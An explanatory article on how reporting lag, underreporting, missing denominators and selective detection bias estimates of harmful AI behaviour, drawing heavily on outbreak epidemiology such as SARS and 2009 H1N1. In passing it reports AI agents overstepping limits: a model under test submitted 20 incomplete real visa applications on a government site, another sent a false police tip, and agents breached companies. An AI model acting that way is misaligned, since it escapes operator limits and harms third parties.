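# Biases in estimating harmful AI behavior rates from early deployment reports

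## What an early count of AI incidents can and cannot say

After a developer releases an AI system, reports of its behavior in ordinary use begin to arrive. Users complain or post screenshots, journalists write stories, companies notify regulators, and the developer's own software flags conversations for review. Developers, regulators and researchers use these reports to estimate how often the system does harm. Their early estimates tend to be wrong for reasons familiar to epidemiologists, who try to estimate how deadly a new disease is in the first weeks of an outbreak. Reports come in late and from an unrepresentative few, and many describe cases whose outcome nobody knows yet.

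Some weeks after releasing a chatbot, a company might have twenty reports of harmful behavior and a regulator asking how often the system misbehaves. The obvious estimate, twenty divided by the number of conversations so far, can be fifty times too low even if every report is accurate.

### What counts as an event

Harmful behavior takes several forms. A *jailbreak* occurs when a user gets past a model's refusals, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. *Misuse* occurs when a user does harm with the model. It may not require a jailbreak, since a fraudster can ask for a polite business letter. *Misbehavior* occurs when the model acts against its instructions or its user's interests. These three forms need separate counts because they have different causes. For example, stricter refusals may reduce jailbreaks without making a model any less likely to stray from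 its assigned task.

US federal guidance makes a similar distinction. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator set. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so the definition excludes cases where an agent follows commands an attacker has hidden in a web page. The document also defines a near-miss as an occurrence that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as separate sources of harm. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) observes that these distinctions are easy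 to lose in practice because a jailbreak and an uninstructed action can produce similar headlines.

Anyone counting incidents also has to decide where one event ends and the next begins. Hoefer describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. An analyst could count this as one event or twenty, and the resulting rates would differ twentyfold.

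### Counts, rates and severity

A rate divides a count of events by *exposure*, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, and the result depends heavily on the unit of exposure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week and 0.01% of messages. The technology site Gizmodo applied those percentages to OpenAI's totals and got about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week. The rate per user is seven times the rate per message because most messages from a person in distress are about something else. A rate per user also depends on the length of the period, since more people will have had at least one such conversation in a year than in a week.

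OpenAI reported signs of suicidal thinking in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages. The definitions differ here too, since the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs. These numbers describe the state of the model's users, not how often the model behaves harmfully. They therefore measure exposure to one particular harm, a bad reply to someone in crisis.

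The share of cases that are severe uses yet another denominator, the number of harmful cases. If four of the twenty reports involve serious injury, the severe share among reported cases is 20%, whatever the number of conversations. The medical counterpart is the case fatality risk, the probability that a person who has a disease dies of it. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) explains that estimates of this risk during an outbreak can be too high because health authorities find severe cases more readily than mild ones, or too low because deaths enter the records late.

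### From events to reports

Four quantities determine how many reports an analyst should expect to have in hand:

**expected reports = exposure × true rate × share ever reported × share of those reported so far**

Suppose the chatbot has had 10 million sessions and the true rate of harmful behavior is 1 in 10,000, which makes 1,000 harmful events. If people will ever report only 5% of them, or 50, and 40% of those reports have arrived, the company has its 20 reports. Dividing 20 by 10 million sessions gives an apparent rate of 1 in 500,000. This is one-fiftieth of the true rate, because only 2% of the harmful events have been reported so far.

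An analyst can recover the true rate by dividing the apparent rate by those two shares, but only if both are known. Chance adds modest uncertainty. If the reports are independent of one another, a count of twenty is compatible with an expected number between about 12 and 31. Uncertainty about the share of events that are ever reported matters much more. With everything else in the example unchanged, twenty reports imply 5,000 events if that share is 1% and 200 if it is 25%.

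A public database could plausibly capture as few as 5% of harms. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, record it and disclose it; the database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope. The biases at these stages multiply. If each filter let through 60% of what reached it, fewer than 5% of harms would reach the database. Epidemiologists call the noticing and recording of events *ascertainment*, and it is biased when some kinds of events are more likely to get through than others. For example, a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media is much more likely to get through than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalizes certain postcodes.

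*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, finds that current legal reporting rules do not reliably ensure that incidents reach the authorities. The public learned of several recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and companies that the firms' AI agents had breached.

The last term changes as time passes, even if the system stays the same. Once all 50 reports from the chatbot's first weeks have arrived, the count for that period will have risen from 20 to 50. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists reporting lag, deployment scale and media attention among the factors that incident counts mix with the true rate of harm. Media attention mainly affects the third term, because a run of news stories prompts people to report incidents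 they otherwise wouldn't have.

The twenty reports are still useful because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, recorded harm sets a lower bound on actual harm. If the reports are true and describe separate events, the rate in the example has been at least 1 in 500,000 so far.

### The opposite error

An analyst with access to the company's internal records can err in the other direction. If the company's software flags 2,000 of the 10 million sessions as suspicious, and reviewers find that 100 of those were harmful, the harmful share is 5%. The true rate is 0.01%, so an analyst who takes 5% as the rate of harm in ordinary use overestimates it by a factor of 500. The reviewers' figure is correct as the share of suspicious-looking sessions that were harmful. The analyst's mistake is using 2,000 in the identity instead of 10 million.

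Counting every flag as a case without reviewing it also inflates the rate. A detector that correctly classifies 99% of harmful sessions and 99% of harmless ones would, if run on all 10 million sessions, flag 990 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. The apparent rate would be roughly a hundred times the true one. OpenAI makes the same point about its search for conversations about suicide and psychosis, comparing it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

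Safety tests can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI tested its updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and scored it as 91% compliant with the desired behavior. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the remaining 9% doesn't estimate how often the model fails people in general. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

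### Late reports and unknown outcomes

*Right truncation* means that recent events are missing from the data because nobody has reported them yet. It affects the last term of the identity. In *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) warn against confusing it with *right-censoring*, where a case is known but observation ends before its outcome occurs.

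One incident Hoefer recounts is a clear case of truncation. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. Anyone counting such incidents at the end of August would have found no record of the tip, not even a pending entry. Delays like this are ordinary. According to Abraham and colleagues, databases typically record AI incidents by the date of the report, which can fall days or months after the event.

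For right-censoring, take a ChatGPT account that OpenAI flagged in June 2025 over conversations describing gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, as Fortune (2026) relates from reporting by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account but judged that the activity did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat. Eight months later a shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge left eight people dead, and OpenAI identified the account as the suspect's, the broadcaster DW reported. A review of OpenAI's records in December 2025 would have included this account, as a case that had ended in a ban with no known harm. (Whether the conversations contributed to the attack is a separate question, which the dates do not settle.)

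Truncation makes the count of events too low. Censoring doesn't change the count, but the severe share will be too low if an analyst files every open case as harmless. Leaving the open cases out makes outcomes seem to appear sooner than they do, because, as Charniga and colleagues point out, this amounts to truncating the data. Truncation also makes the reporting lag look shorter than it is, because the reports already in hand are disproportionately the quick ones. An analyst who relies on them will think most reports have arrived when many have not.

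### Why outsiders rarely know the exposure

The example assumed 10 million sessions. A developer can look that number up, but a regulator, journalist or academic usually cannot. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls this missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field. If reported AI harms doubled in a year, systems might be failing more often, reporting or detection might have improved, or deployment might have doubled. Santoro argues that nobody can tell which without a denominator. This is right, but a denominator would show only whether deployment had grown. An analyst with perfect exposure data could still mistake better reporting for a more dangerous system, because the share of harms that are reported would remain unknown.

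Santoro treats self-driving cars as the exception because regulators can count crashes and miles, but this slightly overstates what the data allow. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the federal crash-reporting data are not adjusted for exposure, and that a fair comparison also depends on where and under what conditions the cars drove. The problem is more obvious in other areas. Nobody keeps a register of synthetic media, so the number of deepfakes is unknown, and it is unclear whether the right unit would be files made, people exposed or occasions for fraud. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but nobody counts the individual decisions that AI shapes.

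Healthcare has better records but still no agreed denominator for incident rates. Santoro considers counting every output a model produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. A hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs. If each stay involved 200, ten adverse outcomes in 1,000 stays would be a rate of 1% per stay, or 1 in 20,000 per output.

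Leaving out the denominator can greatly distort a trend. Mengesha and colleagues looked at US conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how often a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers drew on usage surveys, web traffic and OpenAI's figures to estimate that such failures rose about 1.7-fold, from 2.4 to 4 million, while the conversations in which they could occur tripled, from 4 to 12 million. By these estimates, the failure rate per conversation fell by almost half while the count of incidents grew sixfold.

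That result is tentative. The failure shares came from OpenAI's deliberately hard tests, so the estimates in the millions are probably too high. The downward trend holds only if the overstatement was about the same in both years. The researchers' uncertainty model put 59% of its weight on the rate falling while use rose.

Lin and colleagues point out that the developer or operator holds most of the better exposure data and also has an interest in how the estimate turns out. They ask for open definitions and methods, and for independent replication where feasible, but they do not conclude that companies' own analyses are invalid, since outsiders without the data could not do them at all. For deliberate misuse, even the developer's records may not be enough, because attackers do not identify themselves and their failed attempts go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues tried their method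 on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend in either.

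## Reporting lag and unresolved cases in outbreaks

Epidemiologists in an outbreak usually have a count of the people who have fallen ill and could therefore die, while AI analysts lack an equivalent. But both this count and the record of outcomes lag behind events. Some patients are still ill, so their outcomes are unknown (right-censoring), which distorts estimates of how deadly the disease is. Recent cases that have not yet been reported are missing from the data (right truncation), which distorts estimates of how fast the disease is spreading.

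### Why early fatality estimates are too low

The crude estimate of the case fatality risk is deaths to date divided by cases to date. While an epidemic is growing, most cases are recent, and few of those patients have been ill long enough to die. Suppose a disease kills one patient in ten, always 15 days after the first symptoms, and cases double every 5 days. On the day the total reaches 800 cases, the total 15 days earlier was 100, because cases have doubled three times since. Ten of those 100 patients have died. The crude estimate is 10 in 800, or 1.25%, which is one-eighth of the true risk.

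The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let new cases grow in proportion to e^(rt), where r is the growth rate per day and t is the date. A patient who dies today after s days of illness belongs to the group that fell ill s days ago, and that group was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−rs). If every fatal illness lasted exactly s days, today's deaths would equal today's new cases times the true risk times e^(−rs). Fatal illnesses vary in length, so the formula needs the average of e^(−rs) over all of them. Under steady exponential growth the running totals stand in the same proportion as the daily numbers, which gives:

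**deaths to date ÷ cases to date = true risk × average of e^(−rs)**

Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, call this average the factor of underestimation. With a doubling time of 5 days, r is 0.139 per day, and a fixed delay of 15 days makes the factor one-eighth, as in the example. In Lipsitch and colleagues' example of slower growth, a three-week delay and a two-week doubling time make the crude ratio 2.8 times too low.

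The factor depends on how much the delays vary as well as on their average, so an analyst who knows only the average cannot tell how large the correction should be. If the delays follow an exponential distribution (many short delays and a few very long ones) with mean T, Nishiura and colleagues show that the factor is 1/(1 + rT). For an average delay of 15 days and a doubling time of 5 days, this is about a third, compared with an eighth for a fixed 15-day delay. The factor is larger because some patients die quickly, and those deaths come from the most recent and therefore largest groups of patients.

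As long as growth stays exponential, the factor in the formula does not change with time, so the crude ratio can hold steady for weeks at a fraction of the true risk. It starts to climb when the epidemic slows, as people already counted as cases die and fewer new cases are added.

### SARS in 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new viral disease, spread to about 30 countries in early 2003. *Estimates of SARS death rates revised upward* (CIDRAP News, 2003) reports that health officials first put its death rate at less than 4% and later at 6% to 7%. On May 7 the World Health Organization had reports of 6,903 cases and 495 deaths, a crude ratio of 7.2%. It estimated the true figure at 14% to 15% in a statement that day, reproduced in the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *U.N. Health Agency Puts Overall SARS Death Rate at 14-15 Percent*. The final worldwide count was 8,098 cases and 774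 deaths, or just under 10%.

Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2005), in *Methods for Estimating the Case Fatality Ratio*, recall that when the crude ratio climbed, some observers concluded the SARS virus was evolving to become more lethal. They cite a news story headlined "SARS becoming deadlier: officials". They attribute the apparent change to how the ratio was calculated. In Hong Kong, patients spent an average of 23 days in the hospital, whether they died or recovered. The epidemic there peaked in late March, but in the first week of April the outcome was still unknown for 86% of cases.

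WHO's estimate of 14% to 15% was well above the final worldwide ratio, probably because patients and countries differed rather than because WHO overcorrected for delay. Correcting for delay cannot remove those differences. The estimate came from detailed patient records in Singapore (14%) and Hong Kong (15%), and it was slightly low for Hong Kong, where 302 of the 1,755 patients (17.2%) eventually died. Simpler methods gave 5% to 13% for China, and the rate was 8% in Viet Nam, which had already contained its outbreak. The risk of death also rose steeply with age, from under 1% in people younger than 25 to over 50% in those 65 and older.

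### Correcting for unresolved cases

A second invented disease helps compare the corrections. It kills 10% of patients, always on day 10, and everyone else recovers on day 20. Total cases double every 10 days and have reached 800, so there were 400 ten days ago and 200 twenty days ago. Of the 800 patients, 40 have died, 180 have recovered and 580 are still ill.

| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
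|---|---|---|
| Crude ratio | 40 deaths ÷ 800 cases | 5% |
| Resolved cases only | 40 deaths ÷ (40 deaths + 180 recoveries) | 18% |
| Cases with full follow-up only | 20 deaths ÷ 200 cases at least 20 days old | 10% |
| Survival analysis with two outcomes | 10% die on day 10, and all the rest recover on day 20 | 10% |
| Delay-adjusted denominator | 40 deaths ÷ (800 cases × 0.5) | 10% |

During the SARS outbreak, WHO distrusted fatality rates calculated only from resolved cases, on the grounds that deaths happen sooner than recoveries and so make the estimate too high. In *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, Galvani, Lei and Jewell (2003) applied this method to the worldwide data and got 10.4% on April 21 and 14.7% on May 12. They thought their figures might be too low, because early data from Hong Kong suggested that patients took longer to die than to recover. Ghani and colleagues later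 found that the two average times in Hong Kong were equal, which explained why the method had worked reasonably well there. Even so, its estimate for April 16 was too low, and the confidence interval did not include the eventual fatality rate. Lipsitch and colleagues add that the method is biased if the severity of a case affects whether anyone records its outcome.

Restricting the analysis to cases with full follow-up avoids this problem, but it discards 600 of the 800 cases in the example and may leave almost none early in a real epidemic.

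Survival analysis also uses the unresolved cases. Ghani and colleagues adapted the standard Kaplan-Meier method to handle death and recovery as competing outcomes. For each day after admission, they divided the number of deaths that day by the number of patients still in the hospital and under observation, and did the same for recoveries. A patient who has been in the hospital for 12 days so far contributes to only the first 12 of these daily risks. Combining the daily risks gives the probability of dying and the probability of recovering by the longest stay yet observed.

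Early in an epidemic, the estimated probabilities of death and recovery add up to less than one. Suppose they are 6% and 34%, leaving 60% unaccounted for. Ghani and colleagues divide the remainder in the same proportion as the known outcomes, so the estimated fatality rate is 6 ÷ (6 + 34), or 15%. The estimate is right only if later outcomes resemble earlier ones. A more cautious analyst can report a range, from 6% if all unresolved patients recover to 66% if they all die. Ghani and colleagues recommend the range whenever more than 60% of cases are unresolved.

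They tested the methods on the Hong Kong data as it stood on seven dates in 2003. The survival method gave reasonable estimates from April 30 onward, once fewer than 40% of cases were unresolved. Its earlier estimates were too low, and its April 9 confidence interval did not include the eventual value. A parametric mixture model, which fits smooth curves to the times to death and to recovery, did well until April 30 but then overestimated the risk because the curves fitted the data poorly.

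The choice of method can change a fatality estimate by more than sampling error does. Donnelly, Ghani and colleagues (2003), in *Epidemiological determinants of spread of causal agent of severe acute respiratory syndrome*, analyzed 1,425 Hong Kong cases in two ways while the epidemic was still under way. For patients under 60, a method with fitted curves gave a fatality risk of 13.2% and a method without them gave 6.8%, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. For older patients, the method with fitted curves gave the lower estimate, 43.3% compared with 55.0%. The case definition also affected the results. Ghani and colleagues left out 124 patients who caught SARS after entering the hospital for other conditions, which was the main reason their final fatality figure was 14.2% instead of the official 17.2%.

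### The delay-adjusted denominator

The survival method requires dates of admission, death and recovery for individual patients. Nishiura and colleagues' method requires only the number of new cases each day, the total number of deaths, and the distribution of delays from onset to death. It multiplies the number of cases by the factor of underestimation to estimate how many cases have outcomes reflected in the current death total. In the table, that factor is 0.5 because half of the patients have been ill for at least 10 days.

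The method gives a fatality risk of 18.1% (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 28.1%) when applied to the Hong Kong SARS data up to March 27. This is close to the eventual figure of 17.2%, even though Ghani and colleagues considered the data before April 2 too sparse for any of their methods. But Nishiura and colleagues were working in hindsight and used a published average delay of 35.9 days. An analyst in 2003 could not have taken a delay from an earlier outbreak, because SARS was new. The method overestimated the risk when applied to data up to still earlier dates.

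In the 2009 influenza pandemic, the size of the correction for delayed deaths depended on the assumed delay and on the shape of the epidemic. By May 1, the United States had two deaths among 399 confirmed cases. Nishiura and colleagues' correction raised the estimated fatality rate from 0.50% to 1.23%, with an interval of 0.21% to 3.76%. In Canada, where four of 2,978 patients had died by June 10, the correction raised it only from 0.13% to 0.18%. The assumed delays were the same, but more of the American cases were recent. When the researchers varied the delay distribution within a plausible range, the American estimate ranged from 0.81% to 4.48%.

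The method is also useful before anyone has died. If C patients have fallen ill, none has died, and the factor of underestimation is u, the highest risk of death compatible with the data at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/(uC)). In April 2009 the United States had 42 cases and no deaths. With Nishiura and colleagues' growth rate of 0.183 per day and an average delay of nine days, u is about 0.3, so the 42 cases provide about as much information as 13 resolved ones. The upper limit is then about 21%, compared with 7% if the delay is ignored.

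The R package cfr makes this correction easy to apply. Its guide, *Estimating disease severity while correcting for reporting delays*, applies the correction to data from the 1976 Ebola outbreak in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, using a delay distribution from a more recent outbreak. The correction is sound only if delays in the two outbreaks were similar. According to the guide, using a single best estimate of the delay also makes the result look more certain than it is.

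None of these methods is dependable in the first weeks. Ge and Sun (2020), in *Estimation of Coronavirus Disease Case-Fatality Risk in Real Time*, simulated three ways of calculating the fatality risk of COVID-19 and found that all three were biased early in the epidemic. Correcting for delay also does not correct for the over-detection of severe cases.

### Nowcasting with a reporting triangle

Fatality estimates deal with patients whom the authorities already know about. Nowcasting deals with events that have happened but have not yet reached the records. Suppose 60 events occur every week, and people report 50% of them in the first week, another 30% in the second and the last 20% in the third. At the end of week 3, an analyst can arrange the reports by the week of the event and by how long they took to arrive:

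| Week of event | Arrived in first week | Arrived in second week | Arrived in third week | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 | not yet | 48 |
| 3 | 30 | not yet | not yet | 30 |

Epidemiologists call this a reporting triangle, after the shape of the filled-in cells. The totals of 60, 48 and 30 look like a steep decline, although the true number has not changed. To recover the true numbers, the analyst divides each total by the share of reports that should have arrived by then. Here, 60 ÷ 1, 48 ÷ 0.8 and 30 ÷ 0.5 all equal 60.

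The analyst can work out those shares from the triangle itself. In weeks 1 and 2, second-week reports added 18 to every 30 that arrived in the first week, an increase of 60%. In week 1, third-week reports added 12 to the previous 48, an increase of 25%. Raising week 3's count of 30 by 60% gives 48, and raising that by 25% gives 60. Insurers developed this technique, called the chain ladder, to predict how many claims were still to come. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for public health agencies, most of which still publish uncorrected counts or leave out the most recent days.

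Dividing by a small share also magnifies random variation in the counts. If 24 reports arrived in the first week instead of 30, the estimate for that week would fall from 60 to 48. If none arrived, simple division would give zero however many events had occurred, so Johnson and colleagues' software includes an adjustment for zero counts. It measures uncertainty by producing nowcasts for past dates, using only the data available on each date, and comparing them with the reports that arrived later.

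A nowcast can recover only the events that someone will eventually report. Suppose a chatbot has caused 1,000 harmful events, of which 20 have been reported so far and 50 will ever be reported. A perfect nowcast would estimate 50 events and miss the other 950.

### Why recent delays look too short

The chain ladder works because it estimates third-week reports only from weeks that are at least three weeks old. Pooling all the reports in hand would overstate how quickly they arrive. The triangle contains 138 reports, of which 90 arrived in the first week, 36 in the second and 12 in the third. The pooled first-week share is therefore 65%, when the true share is 50%. Correcting with the pooled shares gives weekly counts of 60, 53 and 46, which reduces the false decline but does not remove it.

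Growth makes this distortion worse because recent events make up more of the data, and they have only had time to produce quick reports. If the true weekly numbers were 60, 120 and 240, the first-week share in the pooled data would be 76%. The analyst would estimate 158 events in week 3, about two-thirds of the real number. In a shrinking epidemic, older events make up more of the data, so the distortion is smaller.

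British deaths from COVID-19 in the spring of 2020 show how severe the truncation can be. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* uses the deaths known on April 9 to illustrate ways of estimating the time from first symptoms to death. The researchers excluded deaths from April 6 onward because only about 80% of deaths are recorded within four days. Most people in the sample had fallen ill in the second half of March, and someone who fell ill on March 20 could be included only if they died within 16 days. But three early studies that corrected for truncation, collected in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, put the average time from symptoms to death at 18 to 20 days. The sample therefore left out many of the people who fell ill on March 20 and would die of the disease, because they were still alive at the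 cutoff.

The usual remedy is to judge each delay against the longest one that could have been observed. A death 12 days after falling ill is weaker evidence of short delays if the patient fell ill 13 days ago than if the patient fell ill 100 days ago, because a much longer delay could not yet have been observed. An analyst who skips this step will underestimate the delay and so make too small a correction in both nowcasts and delay-adjusted fatality estimates. Charniga and colleagues found that epidemiologists rarely handled truncation, censoring and the effects of growth correctly when estimating delays, and that the resulting errors were large enough to affect many later analyses.

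### How COVID-19 nowcasts compared with the final counts

Most tests of nowcasting methods use old data, which hides the difficulties of working in real time. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. The researchers published their scoring rules in advance and collected daily nowcasts from eight independent models between November 22, 2021 and April 29, 2022. Six of the models came from academic groups, one from Germany's public health institute and one from a newspaper. The researchers compared each nowcast, which covered the current day and the previous 28, with the figures available on August 8, 2022.

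The models had to correct for many late reports. German authorities dated each hospitalization by the patient's positive test, so the delay included both the time from test to admission and the time the hospital took to report the admission. The first figure for any day covered only 50% to 60% of the hospitalizations eventually reported for that day. After 14 days the data were about 85% complete, and after 70 days more than 3% of hospitalizations were still missing.

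The government nevertheless tied its restrictions to the uncorrected first figures, with thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 hospitalizations per 100,000 people. First figures were more than 75% complete in Bremen but less than 50% in Saxony. An initial value of 3 would therefore rise to less than 4 in Bremen but more than 6 in Saxony.

Wolffram and colleagues used a score that penalizes a nowcast for missing the final value and for giving a needlessly wide range. By this score, most models had about 80% less error than the uncorrected data, and the best model, ILM, had about 90% less. For the most recent days, an average of all the models did better than any single model.

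Most of the models produced estimates that were slightly too low and ranges that were too narrow, so the final value fell outside the ranges more often than it should have. The estimates were probably low because most teams ignored delays longer than about 40 days. ILM allowed for delays of up to 84 days and used the number of positive tests. When the researchers reran it with a limit of 42 days, its national results became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of its advantage came from something else, probably the test data. ILM and KIT had the most realistic ranges, and both based them on the errors of their past nowcasts.

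Johnson and colleagues later found and fixed a programming error in KIT and built their own software on the corrected method. On the same German data, the software's 50% ranges contained the final value 55% of the time and its 95% ranges 96% of the time. This was a somewhat easier test, because they counted only reports that arrived within 40 days, which excluded the very late reports that had caused errors in most of the original models.

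The worst failures came when delays changed suddenly. In November 2021 the epidemic overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony, and their reporting slowed. Most models had learned the delay pattern of calmer weeks, so their nowcasts were much too low. The same thing happened nationally after the Easter weekend of 2022. Delay patterns are most likely to change in a crisis, when people most need accurate nowcasts. In Bremen, nowcasts made before January 2022 turned out too high because the authorities deleted some incorrect entries that month.

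ILM predicted hospitalizations from positive tests, on the assumption that a roughly constant share of infected people needed a hospital. When the milder Omicron variant replaced Delta in January 2022, that share fell and ILM's nowcasts were too high. Extra data can thus improve a nowcast but also make it vulnerable to changes in the relationship between that data and the outcome being estimated.

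Analysts can allow for some of this drift. Günther, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*, used a model in which the delay could change over time and with the day of the week. Johnson and colleagues found that estimating delays separately for each weekday reduced the error on the German data by 7%. Using a larger group's delays, a natural step when reports are few, was riskier. Reports about children under five arrived after an average of 3.7 days, compared with 5.9 days for people aged 35 to 59. When the researchers applied the national delay pattern to these children, the error was 2.3 times as large as with the children's own data, mostly because the nowcasts were too high.

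## Selective detection of cases in outbreaks

Most cases that are never recorded are mild, and neither nowcasting nor adjusting for delayed deaths corrects for them. People who feel slightly unwell often stay at home, and those who see a doctor may not get a test. Severe cases are therefore overrepresented in the records, which makes the disease look deadlier than it is.

### How selective detection inflates severity

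Let p be the true risk of death, d the probability that health authorities detect a fatal case, and m the probability that they detect a mild one (here, any case the patient survives). The risk of death among detected cases is then:

**observed risk = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × m)**

Suppose 10,000 people catch a disease that kills 1% of them, and the authorities detect 90% of fatal cases and 10% of nonfatal ones. They record 90 of the 100 people who die and 990 of the 9,900 who survive. The observed risk of death is 90 in 1,080, or 8.3%, more than eight times the true risk.

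The formula is simpler in terms of odds, or deaths per survivor. Selective detection multiplies the true odds by d/m. In the example, the true odds are 1 to 99 and d/m is 9, so the observed odds are 9 to 99. Only the ratio of the two detection rates matters, so if the authorities detected 9% of fatal cases and 1% of mild ones, the observed risk would still be 8.3%. Finding more cases reduces the bias only if it brings d/m closer to 1.

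The bias matters most for diseases that rarely kill. With the same detection rates, a disease that kills half its victims would appear to kill 90%, which is less than twice the true figure. Lipsitch and colleagues doubt that a fatality risk of 90% rather than 60% would have changed the response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic. But an eightfold error in the fatality risk of a new influenza strain could make an ordinary flu season look like a catastrophe.

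The same arithmetic applies to the chatbot with twenty reports, four of them involving serious injury. If people are nine times as likely to report a serious injury as a lesser harm, serious injuries make up 2.7% of all cases, compared with 20% of reported cases.

Angelopoulos, Pathak and colleagues prove in *On Identifying and Mitigating Bias* that, if delays are ignored, deaths divided by cases approaches the true risk of death as cases accumulate only if fatal and nonfatal cases are equally likely to be reported. Requiring a laboratory test does not guarantee equal reporting. Lipsitch and colleagues point out that testing reduces the bias if it picks up mild infections, but increases it if doctors mainly test their sickest patients.

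How the authorities find patients can therefore affect how deadly a disease appears. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* examined early COVID-19 cases outside mainland China. Surveillance targeted people who had traveled there, and the estimated fatality risk among those cases was 1.1%. The authorities found cases without such travel through contact tracing or in hospitals, and the estimated risk among them was 3.6%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

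### The 2009 influenza pandemic

A new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. By July 10, countries had reported nearly 100,000 cases and 429 deaths. In *Assessing the severity of the novel influenza A/H1N1 pandemic*, Garske, Legrand and colleagues (2009) put the crude fatality ratio at around 0.5%, similar to the upper end of the range for seasonal flu. The ratio was well below 1% in every country they examined except Mexico. They thought Mexico's ratio was higher probably because it was reporting mainly severe cases, not because the virus there was more dangerous.

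*Impact of antiviral treatment and hospital admission delay on risk of death* later found that 2% of Mexican patients who tested positive died, as did 14% of those in the hospital. It attributed these high death rates mainly to surveillance that missed mild cases, but added that other countries may have had fewer deaths partly because they gave antiviral drugs to more patients.

Travelers provided an early indication of how many cases Mexico was missing. Other countries were watching for flu in people returning from Mexico, so they could detect infections that would have gone unnoticed there. *Use of Cumulative Incidence of Novel Influenza A/H1N1 in Foreign Travelers* (Lipsitch, Lajous and colleagues, 2009) counted 283 cases among visitors who had spent about 2.4 million person-days in Mexico during April, or 117 cases per million person-days. At the same daily risk, Mexico's 107 million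 residents would have had about 375,000 cases that month. More cautious assumptions gave 113,000, still far more than the 1,204 cases Mexico had confirmed.

The researchers considered even these figures lower bounds. Residents probably had more contact with infected people than tourists did, and the travelers' home countries also missed mild cases. Around one New York school, more than 1,000 people reported a flu-like illness during a period when officials had identified only 74 cases.

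Detection became more selective as the 2009 influenza pandemic grew. Laboratories could not keep up, and in June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked countries to concentrate testing on severe and fatal cases. By the time WHO declared the pandemic over in August 2010, it had received reports of fewer than a million cases and more than 18,449 deaths (Van Kerkhove, Hirve and colleagues, 2013). Dividing deaths by cases gives a fatality ratio of at least 1.8%. *Estimating age-specific cumulative incidence for the 2009 influenza pandemic*, the paper that gives these counts, used antibody studies in 19 countries to estimate a ratio of about 0.02%.

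Other researchers also looked for a better denominator. Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues (2009), in *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States*, combined hospital records and surveys from two cities. *Risk Factors and Immunity in a Nationally Representative Population* used blood samples from across New Zealand. The results differ enormously:

| Estimate | Who counts as a case | Deaths per 100,000 cases |
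|---|---|---|
| Reports to WHO by August 2010 | Reported cases | More than 1,800 |
| Garske and colleagues, crude ratio | Reported cases | About 500 |
| Presanis and colleagues, hospital records and surveys | People with symptoms | 48 |
| Presanis and colleagues, telephone survey | People with symptoms | 7 |
| Van Kerkhove and colleagues | Everyone infected | About 20 |
| *Risk Factors and Immunity in a Nationally Representative Population* | People with symptoms | 8.2 |
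| *Risk Factors and Immunity in a Nationally Representative Population* | Everyone infected | 4.5 |

Some of the variation comes from how a case is defined. In New Zealand, 45% of people with antibodies reported no symptoms, so counting every infection instead of only those with symptoms nearly halves the fatality risk. But this cannot explain a difference of a hundredfold or more, most of which comes from mild cases missing from the official counts.

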